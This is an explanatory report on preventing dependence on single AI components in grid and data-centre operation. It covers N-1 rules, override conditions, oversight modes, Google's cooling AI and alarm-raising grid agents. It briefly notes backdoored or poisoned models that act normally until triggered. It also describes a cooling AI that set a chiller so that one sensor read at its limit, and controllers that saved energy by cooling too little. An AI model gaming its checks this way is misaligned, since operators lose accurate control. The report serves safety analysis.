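# Accountability Rules and Human Override as Safeguards against Dependence on a Single AI Component in Energy Systems

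## What a single point of failure is, and what accountability and override rules are meant to do

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Engineers design electric power grids to keep working if any one line, transformer or power station fails without warning. Grid operators now also use artificial intelligence (AI) software that forecasts demand, recommends actions to control-room staff or operates equipment by itself. This software becomes a single point of failure when the people who run the grid can no longer work without it, or cannot overrule it when it is wrong. Proposals for preventing this usually rely on accountability rules, which specify in advance who answers for each decision, and override protocols, which let people reject, stop or replace what the AI does.

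### How a grid runs, and the N-1 rule

Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. The frequency of the alternating current (nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America) falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when it is below generation. Reserves correct these imbalances in layers. The EU rulebook for high-voltage grids, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), distinguishes reserves that contain a frequency deviation, reserves that restore the frequency to its nominal value, and reserves that replace those already in use. The first layer works automatically because no person could react in the seconds available.

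The system operator makes the slower decisions. The term can mean the control-room staff responsible for running the grid in real time or the organisation that employs them. The staff monitor power flows, voltages, frequency, reserves, generation and demand. They act through operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, turbines and valves. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop with grid, railway and air-traffic organisations to describe what happens when a line is about to overload. Engineers can change how lines connect, order power stations to raise or lower their output, limit consumption or use batteries. They look for a remedy by hand and check it in a simulation. They rely heavily on experience because automated assistants are still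 rare in control rooms.

The N-1 rule requires a power system to keep running within its limits after the loss of any one major element. N stands for the full set of elements in service. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, supply a city that consumes 1,400. Each line carries 700 and neither is near its limit, but the arrangement breaks the rule because if one line trips, the other has to carry all 1,400. The operator must either keep the flow lower or have a remedy ready that works before the remaining line overheats.

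The regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires each operator to keep a list of contingencies (losses that could endanger the grid), simulate them at least every 15 minutes, and prepare remedies where a simulation ends outside the limits. After a real loss, the operator must return the system to a normal state as soon as possible. The weakened grid then counts as the new N, so it must be able to survive a further loss. This duty lapses during switching and while the operator prepares a remedy. It also does not apply where the consequences would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise.

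The rule mostly deals with losses one at a time. Several losses with a common cause form an "exceptional contingency", which operators must add to the list when weather or operating conditions make it much more likely, or when its impact would be high. The list consists of equipment, but a forecasting model or control-room program can fail while every line is in service. EU law treats control-room tools separately. Operators must have backups for their monitoring, switching, communication and security analysis tools, and every year they must review a continuity plan for the loss of critical tools. If such tools fail and stay unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the grid is legally in an emergency state, whatever the condition of its equipment. This clause does not cover a tool that keeps running but gives wrong answers, which is the harder case with AI.

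### Where AI enters, and how it becomes indispensable

AI takes four roles in grid operation, each more independent than the last. It can forecast demand or wind output, mostly hours to days ahead. It can recommend an action, which an operator has minutes to consider. Under supervised control it adjusts equipment over seconds or minutes while a person watches, and under autonomous control it may act within milliseconds. These time scales are rough, and the roles overlap. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, covers the use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) in the first two roles, for more accurate forecasts and real-time recommendations to operators.

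A wrong command carried out within milliseconds leaves nobody time to object, but more of the grid can depend on a forecast, so the danger should not be ranked by the same scale. European operators must build up-to-date load and generation forecasts into their day-ahead and intraday grid models and use those models for their security analysis. If one AI produced those forecasts, its error would pass into both the schedule and the N-1 simulation that should reveal a bad schedule. The AI would be a single point of failure because everything downstream depends on its output. The regulation does require operators to compare forecasts with actual values and to look for the cause when accuracy is insufficient. This comparison will expose a forecaster that drifts over weeks, but it gives less protection against one that fails on a single extraordinary day.

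A grid can also come to depend on an AI despite having a good manual alternative, if people lose the skill to use it. Mussi and colleagues warn that current AI decision support often adds monotonous monitoring and makes the people doing it less engaged. They also want systems to preserve human skills as automation takes over more of the thinking. The loss of skill is hard to see from outside because the organisation still has staff and a written manual procedure, even though nobody has used that procedure on a busy evening for years.

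Backups don't help when they share the AI's faulty data or model. Even two forecasting programs from different suppliers will both be wrong if they read the same faulty weather feed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which concerns catastrophes far larger than blackouts, makes the general point that failures may become correlated where institutions depend on shared models or decision pipelines. An attacker can also cause such a failure deliberately, because a spare copy of a model carries any backdoor planted in the original. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes how an adversary may poison training data or plant a backdoor, after which the model appears to work normally until a trigger sets it off.

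### What the two safeguards consist of

An accountability rule sets out in advance who may make a decision, who must answer for it, and what record must be kept. Automation increases the need for such rules because, as Sharma and Pursiainen argue, delegating operational decisions blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. Grid operators already follow such rules among themselves. According to Mussi and colleagues, when a problem involves several control centres or companies, operational rules designate a lead operator beforehand, by geography or by escalation to management.

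A closer precedent for AI advice is the treatment of regional security coordinators, bodies that recommend actions to the grid operators of several countries. The European Commission wrote in the recitals to its regulation (the explanatory paragraphs ahead of the binding articles) that each operator decides individually whether to follow a recommendation and remains responsible for the security of its own area. The binding text on EUR-Lex also requires the coordinators to report every year how often operators refused their recommended actions, and why. These rules cover authority, responsibility and record-keeping, and could be adapted to AI with few changes. However, the reporting is biased because operators must give a reason for refusing a recommendation, while the count of refusals doesn't show when they accepted a bad one. A similar rule for AI would make it easier to agree with the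 system than to refuse its advice.

An override protocol is a set procedure by which a person or an independent device rejects, stops or replaces what an automatic system does. Rejecting a recommendation is easier than stopping a controller, because the grid stays as it was. Stopping a controller leaves the equipment uncontrolled unless there is a fallback, which is a way of running the system once the AI has been switched off or overruled. The fallback may be manual operation, an older program or a fixed safe setting. Mussi and colleagues list clear notifications to operators and the ability to revert to manual control among the requirements for safety-critical AI.

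Accountability and override rules depend on each other. An accountable person who has no way to intervene can only take the blame for a failure, and operators tend not to use an override when nobody has clear authority to do so. Accountability is also useful mostly before a failure, because it gives someone a reason to pay for drills and spare equipment that look wasteful when nothing is going wrong.

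Adaptive decision-making goes beyond both. It is an organisation's ability to change how it decides when events leave the range its tools were built for. Protocols cover situations that somebody foresaw. For other situations, NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US energy laboratory, lists habits that a grid organisation should have: a reluctance to simplify, deference to people with specialised knowledge, and enough understanding of the current state of the system to adapt in real time. Sharma and Pursiainen give a similar account of crises, in which people draw on past experience, imagine alternatives and improvise. They also note that stress and information overload degrade judgement, and that people under pressure attend to less and tolerate less complexity. They argue for keeping people involved because AI and people fail in different ways.

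### Four modes of oversight

How much a person can do depends on where the arrangement places that person. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes.

| Mode | Role of the person | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | None in routine operation; the AI works within safety limits and fallbacks set beforehand | Balancing load within milliseconds; stopping cascading electrical failures |
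| On the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Predictive maintenance; steady-state operation |
| In the loop | Approves each high-impact action before the system may carry it out | Restoring service; reconfiguring the network |
| In command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery, large-scale failures |

Sharma and Pursiainen call the distinction between a human on the loop and a human in the loop crucial. The difference is clearest when the person does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or absence. The AI's action then goes ahead, right or wrong, if the person is on the loop, but not if the person is in the loop. Holding the action back is safe if it was a mistake and dangerous if it would have relieved an overheating line. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether a wrong action or a late one does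 more harm, and on a grid this can change within the hour.

The four modes can therefore operate side by side or replace one another. A utility might let an AI balance load on its own, require approval before it re-energises a district, and switch to human command during a storm. However, the scheme is argued from literature and standards, and the paper includes no trial of it. The scheme also assumes that people can carry out the oversight it assigns them. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far human oversight is feasible, even as laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly demand it.

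### Six conditions for an override

An override can work only if six things are in place at the same time. This list combines requirements from the EU grid rules, the control-room practice that Mussi and colleagues describe, and the standards that Sharma and Pursiainen review; no single source gives it in this form. Each of the nine cases that follow tests this list.

1. A noticed fault. Somebody, or some independent device, has to detect that the AI is wrong or has stopped. A crash may announce itself. A plausible wrong answer does not.

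2. Authority. The person who notices must have the right to act without first seeking permission, or must be able to reach someone who has it.

3. Time. Grid engineers work with what Mussi and colleagues call the Last Time To Decide: the deadline minus the lead time of the action. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 to change its output, the operator has 8 minutes to decide. Any minutes spent discovering that the AI's advice is wrong come out of those 8.

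4. A working path to the equipment. The command has to reach the breaker or the turbine. If it travels through the same computers that have failed, the operator's authority is worth little.

5. Skill. The person must know what to do instead. Under the rules on EUR-Lex, nobody may work unsupervised in a European transmission control room without certification, which lasts at most five years unless the operator extends it, and training must include simulator work and operation in all system states. Since losing the control-room tools for over 30 minutes is one definition of an emergency state, that training ought to include working without them.

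6. A fallback. There must be another way to run the system, and it has to be ready. A fallback that needs two hours to start is no answer to a problem that allows 8 minutes.

Human override fails if any one of the six conditions is missing. For illustration, if each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 74% of the time. In practice, the conditions are not independent. A cyberattack can cut off access to the equipment and also disable the screens on which staff would have noticed the fault, and an hour of confusion uses up time while also testing their skill. Drills that check one condition at a time will miss these combined failures.

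### A worked example of common-cause failure

In a hypothetical control room, an AI makes 1,000 important recommendations a year, and 10 of them are wrong. An operator reviews every recommendation and catches 90 per cent of the errors. If the operator's judgement is independent of whatever misled the AI, the operator catches 9 errors and misses 1.

Now suppose that 5 of the 10 errors come from bad data, such as a faulty sensor reading that feeds both the AI and the operator's screens. The operator misses all 5 because the recommendations are right according to the data on those screens. The operator still catches 90 per cent of the other 5, so an average of 0.5 a year get through. In total, 5.5 errors a year now get through instead of 1, and the operator catches only 45 per cent of all errors despite being as competent and diligent as before.

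The natural reaction is to require a second signature. Let E be the number of wrong recommendations, c the share that come from data misleading everyone who reads it, d the share of the remaining errors that each reviewer catches, and n the number of reviewers, working independently. The number of errors that get through is then

E × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − d)ⁿ].

Suppose there are 10 errors (E = 10), half of them come from shared data (c = 0.5), and each reviewer catches 90% of the rest (d = 0.9). One reviewer lets 5.5 errors through, two let 5.05 through and three let 5.005 through. Adding reviewers never brings the total below 5, because they all look at the same wrong number. Even if only 1 error in 10 came from shared data, one reviewer would let 1.9 through, almost double the 1 that would get through if all the errors were independent.

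Even these calculations overstate the benefit of extra approvals, because they assume that a second reviewer who sees the first one's signature checks just as hard. That is doubtful given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. Each approval also uses some of the time left before the Last Time To Decide, and with three names on a decision it is less clear who is accountable for it.

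A source of information that the common fault cannot affect does lower the total number of errors that get through. Suppose the control room installs a separate sensor with its own communication line, and it exposes 4 of the 5 bad-data errors. The operator can now see 9 of the 10 errors and catches 90 per cent of those, so an average of 0.9 visible errors and the 1 hidden error get through, for a total of 1.9. That one sensor reduces the total more than any number of additional signatures would, provided that its reading does not pass through the same database as the first and that somebody looks at it. The same reasoning applies to the machine's side. ISO/IEC TR 5469, one of the standards documents that Sharma and Pursiainen discuss, includes the option of placing safety functions that use no AI around AI-controlled equipment, so that a limit still holds when both the AI and the person watching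 it are wrong.

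## Google's data-centre cooling, an AI in direct control with a human override

In 2018 Google let an AI run the cooling plant in several of its data centres. A conventional controller could take over, and staff could switch the AI off at any time. Servers turn electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers carry out of the building. Without cooling the servers overheat, so an AI that nobody could overrule would be a single point of failure for every service running on them.

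### From advice to direct control

At first, the AI only made recommendations, which staff vetted and carried out by hand. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks, a form of machine learning, on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would break an operating limit.

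This put a human in the loop. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and that the staff asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The 2018 version therefore controlled the equipment directly, and the staff moved from in the loop to on the loop, where they supervised the system and could override it. The pressure to remove the approval step came from the staff themselves, and a grid control room that receives a recommendation every few minutes could expect the same pressure from its operators.

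### One control cycle

Gamble and Gao outline the cycle. More detail comes from BCOOLER, a later system that DeepMind and Google built with Trane, a supplier of building controls, for a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER's algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own actions. The data-centre cycle ran as follows.

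1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.

2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.

3. The software discarded combinations that it expected to break a safety limit, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

4. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen settings against its own list of limits.

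5. The local system applied the settings.

BCOOLER considered up to 100,000 combinations per cycle and left a margin for its own uncertainty. Ten networks each made a prediction. The software kept a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction for a measurement such as water temperature, σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions (how far they disagree), u is the upper limit, and α, which the team set to 1, fixes the size of the margin. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the sum is 44.7 and the combination stays. If it is 1.0, the sum is 45.2 and the software discards it.

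The margin depends on how much the ten networks' predictions differ, measured by σ. All ten were trained on the same data, so a faulty sensor can bias their predictions in the same direction. σ is then small, and the margin shrinks when it should grow. BCOOLER also experimented in 5% of cycles, about 14 a day, by favouring promising settings with uncertain predicted outcomes, because trying these would provide the most information. The predicted limits still applied, but an operator would find such experiments harder to justify on a heavily loaded grid.

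The local check in step 4 doesn't depend on the networks. It stops a setting outside the limits whether the cause is a bad prediction, a software bug or a corrupted message. It can't stop a setting that is within the limits but wrong for the conditions, and it can miss a violation if a sensor it shares with the AI is inaccurate. Luo and colleagues describe a site where the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, which the team used to judge whether the water stayed under its 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, so that the main sensor read 45°F. The paper presents this as a clever correction, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was reading low, the water was too warm, and any check that used that sensor would have passed it.

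### The eight safeguards and the six conditions

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The table sets each against the six conditions for an override.

| Safeguard | Condition it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates, which remove low-confidence actions | A noticed fault | Errors made with high confidence |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | A noticed fault | Bad settings within the limits; faulty shared sensors |
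| Continuous monitoring for breaches of safety limits | A noticed fault | Faults that breach no limit |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A working path, for the AI's commands | What happens while the link is down |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a breach | Time; a fallback | Faults that breach no limit |
| Smooth transfer during failover | A fallback | Whether the backup can manage the conditions it takes over |
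| On-site rules as backup | A fallback | Whether anyone still tests and updates the rules |
| Human override that supersedes the AI | Authority; a working path | Whether staff notice the fault in time |

None of the eight safeguards maintains operators' skill. This matters less here than it would elsewhere, because an operator who leaves AI control hands the plant to conventional rules rather than running it by hand. Manual skill, which staff may have lost by then, becomes critical only if the rules fail too. But operators still have to know when to leave AI control, and the AI's successes make that harder. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator whom Gamble and Gao quote, was amazed to see the AI use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. A colleague who saw the same readings without the explanation might have taken them for a fault. Staff who have seen unusual behaviour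 turn out well have less reason to intervene when there is a real fault.

The operators define the safety limits and may leave AI control whenever they choose, but Gamble and Gao don't say who would be accountable for an outage if the AI had stayed within those limits and nobody had intervened.

BCOOLER's AI settings took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. By default, a conventional controller ran each building using a set of fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations. Control returned to these rules automatically if the AI breached a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce any action. The developers and Trane could each end AI control by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After that, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume. This arrangement made it easier to stop the AI than to restart it, whereas the European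 reporting rule for regional security coordinators favours accepting advice.

The automatic failover was needed in practice. The facility managers had never had to write down their limits in a form that software could use, and the team ended up with 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements. Some of these limits conflicted, and in some cycles no permissible action remained. Luo and colleagues also found some data problems only when they watched the system closely or saw that it had lost control of the plant, so the failover in effect served as one of their fault alarms.

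Early versions of the model had a more worrying fault, which triggered no alarm. They predicted measurements well, but their predictions did not depend on the settings they were supposed to choose. The training data came from the conventional controller, which rarely varied many of its settings, so the model could score well without learning what those settings did. Anyone who judged the AI by its forecasting accuracy alone would have approved it. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

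### The savings, and who measured them

Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, which reduced the PUE overhead (the energy the building uses beyond its computing equipment) by 15%. They tested the system on a live data centre by switching its recommendations on and off, and published a graph of one typical day. The saving is a much smaller share of the whole building's energy use. If the servers use 10 megawatts and the building uses 11.2 in total, a 15% cut in the overhead saves 0.18 megawatts, or 1.6% of the total.

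Gamble and Gao reported an improvement of 12% when direct AI control launched and about 30% nine months later. They compared the electricity needed per ton of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed) with the historical record from before AI control. This comparison can't separate the AI's effect from changes in weather, server load or equipment. Gamble and Gao attribute the later gains to additional data. BCOOLER's savings also grew over time, and Luo and colleagues offered more data, software fixes and favourable autumn weather as possible explanations.

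In a more rigorous test, the AI controller BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran each site on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so it was a stronger baseline than most buildings would have.

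All these figures come from the developer or its partners. The 2018 account, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), also appeared on Google's blog, and its first author was a Google employee. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that a 2018 paper by Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the two Trane sites as live experiments, but not as a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source to establish it.

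Gamble and Gao state that the system operated safely and dependably, but they don't report how many automatic failovers occurred, how often staff left AI control, or how many faults the safeguards missed. Readers can't check the statement without those numbers, which matter more than the savings for judging an override.

### What researchers published in 2025 and 2026

Google's results are now eight to ten years old, and other groups have since tried similar systems. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that ran the units blowing cold air into two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China for over 2,000 hours during 2024. The operator at first let it control only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and then all of them. This gradual expansion is a useful safeguard that Google's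 list doesn't include, because while the AI controls 4 units, the other 7 stay on conventional control and can make up for at least part of a failure.

Zhan and colleagues report no safety violations and an efficiency gain of 14–21%. Their efficiency measure includes the air-cooling units but not the chillers that supply them with cold water, and the AI tended to open the cold-water valves slightly wider. The largest gains come from comparing a few days in October and November with conventional control on two days in May. The company whose data centre they used provided some of the funding and several co-authors.

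Other results show that a controller can easily save energy by cooling too little. On a small test installation, Zhan and colleagues found that two rival learning methods used less energy but let the air in front of the servers exceed its temperature limit too often. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, one learned controller used about 13% less power to cool the computing equipment than the standard controller did, but it kept temperatures in the ideal range only 64.91% of the time, against 76.92%. When the learned controller also controlled the valves, it kept temperatures in range about as often as the standard one, at 77.13%, and still used less power.

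*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further check before any setting reaches the plant. The software first tests each candidate action in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with sensor data. An expert can then approve the action, change it or fall back on a conservative strategy, but this review is optional. Because the twin relies on the plant's sensors, a bad reading could distort both the AI's choice of action and the test of it. The reported saving of up to 4.09% comes from the twin, not from live control.

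Zhang and colleagues cite Uptime Institute industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, partly because they had become more aware that AI could add new points of failure. There is little published evidence to reassure them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, concludes that for learned cooling control, "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

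### How far the case carries over to a grid

People have more time to intervene in a cooling system than in a power grid. BCOOLER chose new settings every five minutes, and the researchers discarded two hours of data after each handover because its effects lingered. Google's data centres were easier still to control, since their cooling demand is relatively stable. Some grid tasks, such as scheduling batteries hours ahead, are also slow enough for an AI to control with a human override. A sudden fall in frequency must be contained too quickly for a person to step in, so that task has to rely on fixed limits and automatic protection.

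A second difference is that Google owns both the servers and the cooling plant and bears the cost if they fail, so it can decide internally who may overrule the AI. On a power grid, switching a line in one operator's area can overload a line in a neighbour's, and the neighbour may have no say in the decision and no way to reverse it. Even at the Trane sites, the developers, the controls company and the facility managers needed long discussions to agree on limits for a single cooling plant, and they still ended up with conflicting limits.

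The fallback is the hardest part to copy elsewhere. A conventional controller can run a cooling plant indefinitely, and the main cost is a larger electricity bill. At the Trane sites, it ran every other day during the experiment, which showed that it worked. A grid operator who leaves an AI on for years has no such proof of the fallback without scheduling regular days with the AI off.

The backup rules also have to work from whatever state the AI leaves the cooling system in. Google limited its AI to a narrower operating range than it might have, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. Gamble and Gao expected to widen that range as the technology matured, which could mean the backup rules take over in conditions they handle less well.

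Grid operators would be more tempted than building managers to let an AI run a system beyond what the conventional method can handle. BCOOLER saved the least energy in hot weather and at high load, when equipment was near its maximum and there was little left to adjust, so a building manager could switch it off at those times and lose little. Grid operators would want an AI most at those times, to fit more power through lines that are already almost full. If the AI then failed, the conventional method would take over a grid with less spare capacity than it needs. An operator who wants a failover as dependable as Google's would have to keep flows at a level that the conventional method can handle, and give up part of the AI's benefit.

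## Grid-control agents trained to call for a human operator

Google's staff had to notice for themselves when the cooling AI made a mistake that broke no limit. An AI can instead be trained to call for a person before it fails. RTE, the company that operates France's high-voltage grid, tried this in 2021 as part of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions for software that controls a simulated grid. *Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' review of the earlier editions, envisions AI assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous system. The next edition, called "with trust", therefore scored the software on its alarms as well as on how it ran the grid.

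### The simulated grid

Entrants submit an agent, a program that reads the state of the grid every five simulated minutes and chooses an action. The "with trust" grid had 36 substations (the nodes where lines, power stations and consumers connect), according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the actions available. An agent could disconnect or reconnect a line, or reroute power by changing which lines join each other inside a substation. There were more than 70,000 of these cheap actions. An agent could also order some power stations to produce more and others less, which is called redispatching, but this cost more.

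A second program, the opponent, disconnected one of ten lines about once a day and kept it out of service for two to eight hours. It chose heavily loaded lines more often, and the agent got no warning. Any line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, tripped automatically. Its power then shifted to other lines, which could overload in turn. The run ended in "game over" as soon as any demand went unmet, typically after such a cascade.

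### The alarm and the attention budget

At any step, an agent could raise an alarm naming one of three regions as the likely place of trouble. The alarm affected only the score, not the simulated grid, and nobody took over.

An alarm counted if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the blackout, and the ideal was 35 minutes. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator with less than 10 minutes can't study the problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is not selective enough.

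To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, the organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent with less than 1 point couldn't raise an alarm. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in quick succession, but could average no more than about 1.5 a day over a long period.

The alarm score for a scenario was 100 if there was no blackout and −200 if there was a blackout without a valid alarm. If a valid alarm came m minutes before the blackout, the score was

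100 × [1 − ((35 − m)/25)²] × F,

where F was 1 if the alarm named the right region and 2/3 if it didn't. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square, but the scores in its results table fit only the squared version.) If an agent sent several valid alarms, the best one counted.

| Alarm before the blackout | Score, right region | Score, wrong region |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −200 | −200 |
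| 15 minutes | 36 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 43 |
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 |
| 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |
| 75 minutes | −200 | −200 |

The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest. An agent that avoided a blackout got the full 100 points no matter how many false alarms it raised. False alarms hurt an agent only by using up its attention budget, so it had no reason to save attention it was unlikely to need.

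### An alarm that came too late, and one that wasted attention

In one of the test scenarios, the two best agents both raised an alarm 100 minutes into the week. The winner's grid blacked out 10 minutes later, and it scored −200, the same as for no alarm at all. The runner-up's grid lasted until 15 minutes after the alarm, and it scored 24 because its alarm came just early enough to count but named the wrong region. A real operator would have gained little from the extra five minutes. If the only remedy had been a power station that needs 12 minutes to change its output, the winner's operator could not have used it in time, and the runner-up's operator would have had 3 minutes to decide.

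As an example of wasted attention, suppose an agent with a full budget raises alarms at 09:00, 09:05 and 09:10 over an overload that it then clears by itself. The budget is now 0 and takes 16 hours to recover to 1. If the grid blacks out at 20:00, the ideal time for an alarm is 19:25, but by then the budget has reached only about 0.64, so the agent can't raise one and scores −200. Similarly, the runner-up in the competition raised an alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, which was too early to count, and then ran out of budget.

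### Results from 2021

These results are five years old, but they remain the most detailed published test of the alarm design. The competition attracted 100 participants. According to its official page, CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), the organisers ran each entrant's final agent only once on a private dataset, so entrants could not tune their agents to it. The test covered 24 week-long scenarios.

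The winner and the runner-up each kept the grid running in 16 scenarios and failed in 8. The winner raised a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts (63%), and the runner-up before 4 of 8 (50%). Judging by the scores, only one of these nine valid alarms named the right region, so an operator who trusted the other eight would have looked in the wrong place first. Random guessing among three regions would get about three of the nine right on average.

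Marot and colleagues don't report how many alarms were false, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day over 24 runs totaling about 132 simulated days, or roughly 83 alarms, and gave valid warnings of 5 blackouts. The runner-up raised about 0.78 a day, or roughly 106 alarms, and gave valid warnings of 4. The budget allowed at most three alarms in the hour before a blackout. Even if each agent had raised all three before every blackout, about 70% of the winner's alarms and 77% of the runner-up's would not have been followed by a blackout within an hour. Some of these may have marked a real danger that the agent then averted, but they would still have interrupted an operator.

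Most missed warnings came right after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line, when the grid collapsed too quickly for an alarm to help. The winner's alarm method was poorly suited to such cases because it started only once there was an overload. It then searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would clear the overload and raised an alarm only if it found none, which avoided some false alarms.

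Marot and colleagues then tested two simple alarm rules, each with a passive agent that never acted and with a more capable one. Neither agent completed any of the 24 month-long scenarios, so every run ended in a blackout that the rules could have warned of. The basic rule raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios with the passive agent and 10 with the more capable one. An extended rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, much as an N-1 check does. It gave a valid warning in 21 scenarios with the passive agent and 13 with the more capable one.

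The gap between the two agents suggests that better AI may not make handovers easier. A passive agent's failures are predictable because an untreated overload usually gets worse. A capable agent solves the simple problems itself, so most of its remaining failures are hard to foresee. As the AI improves, operators get fewer blackouts but may get less warning of those that still happen.

### Warnings about what could go wrong

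The 2023 edition changed what the agents had to predict. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network*, a white paper by the winner, Artelys (2024), explains that agents had to raise an alert if they might be unable to handle the loss of a line in the next hour. This was more useful than predicting when a blackout would come, since an agent can't foresee a random line failure but can work out whether the grid would survive one. The operator can also act on the alert before anything breaks, for example by lowering the flow on the lines concerned.

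The top three agents scored 61.13, 48.97 and 46.55 for their alerts. Artelys had slightly lower operating scores than the runner-up and wasted more renewable energy, so it won because of its alerts. Its white paper doesn't report how many alerts were missed or false. It describes designing the interface between operator and machine as probably the most crucial task before such agents can be used in a control room.

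Another approach is to have a separate program predict when the agent will fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) tested five such predictors, and the best was correct 87% of the time about whether the grid would survive. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false, because blackouts are rare. Suppose a blackout follows in 10 of every 1,000 hours, and a predictor is right 87% of the time both when a blackout is coming and when it isn't. It would catch about 9 of the 10 blackouts and raise about 129 false alarms. Blackouts are far rarer on a real grid, so nearly every alarm there would be false.

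### AI4REALNET in 2025 and 2026

Much of this work now continues in AI4REALNET, a research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include RTE and TenneT, another grid operator, and the project also covers railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's report to the EU for the year to September 2025, describes three levels of control: people keep full control with AI support, people and AI learn from each other and decide jointly, or the AI has full control.

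The main grid scenario is congestion, where a line is overloaded, or would be if another were lost, and an assistant recommends what to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into eight functions. The assistant establishes the context, anticipates events, helps the operator, communicates with the operator and learns from the operator's choices. Other functions select how the person and the AI interact, check compliance with regulations, and monitor the AI's behaviour for anomalies. Monitoring matters most for an override because, in the 2021 competition, the agent that had misjudged the grid also had to judge whether it needed help, so one error could cause both the blackout and the missing alarm. A separate monitor with its own data and model can avoid this common-cause failure.

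Control rooms have adopted far less than the framework describes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the operator. It offers only the first of the framework's three levels, full human control, and they write that it still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability. Without these measures, GridOptions has no tested way to warn operators when its advice is unreliable.

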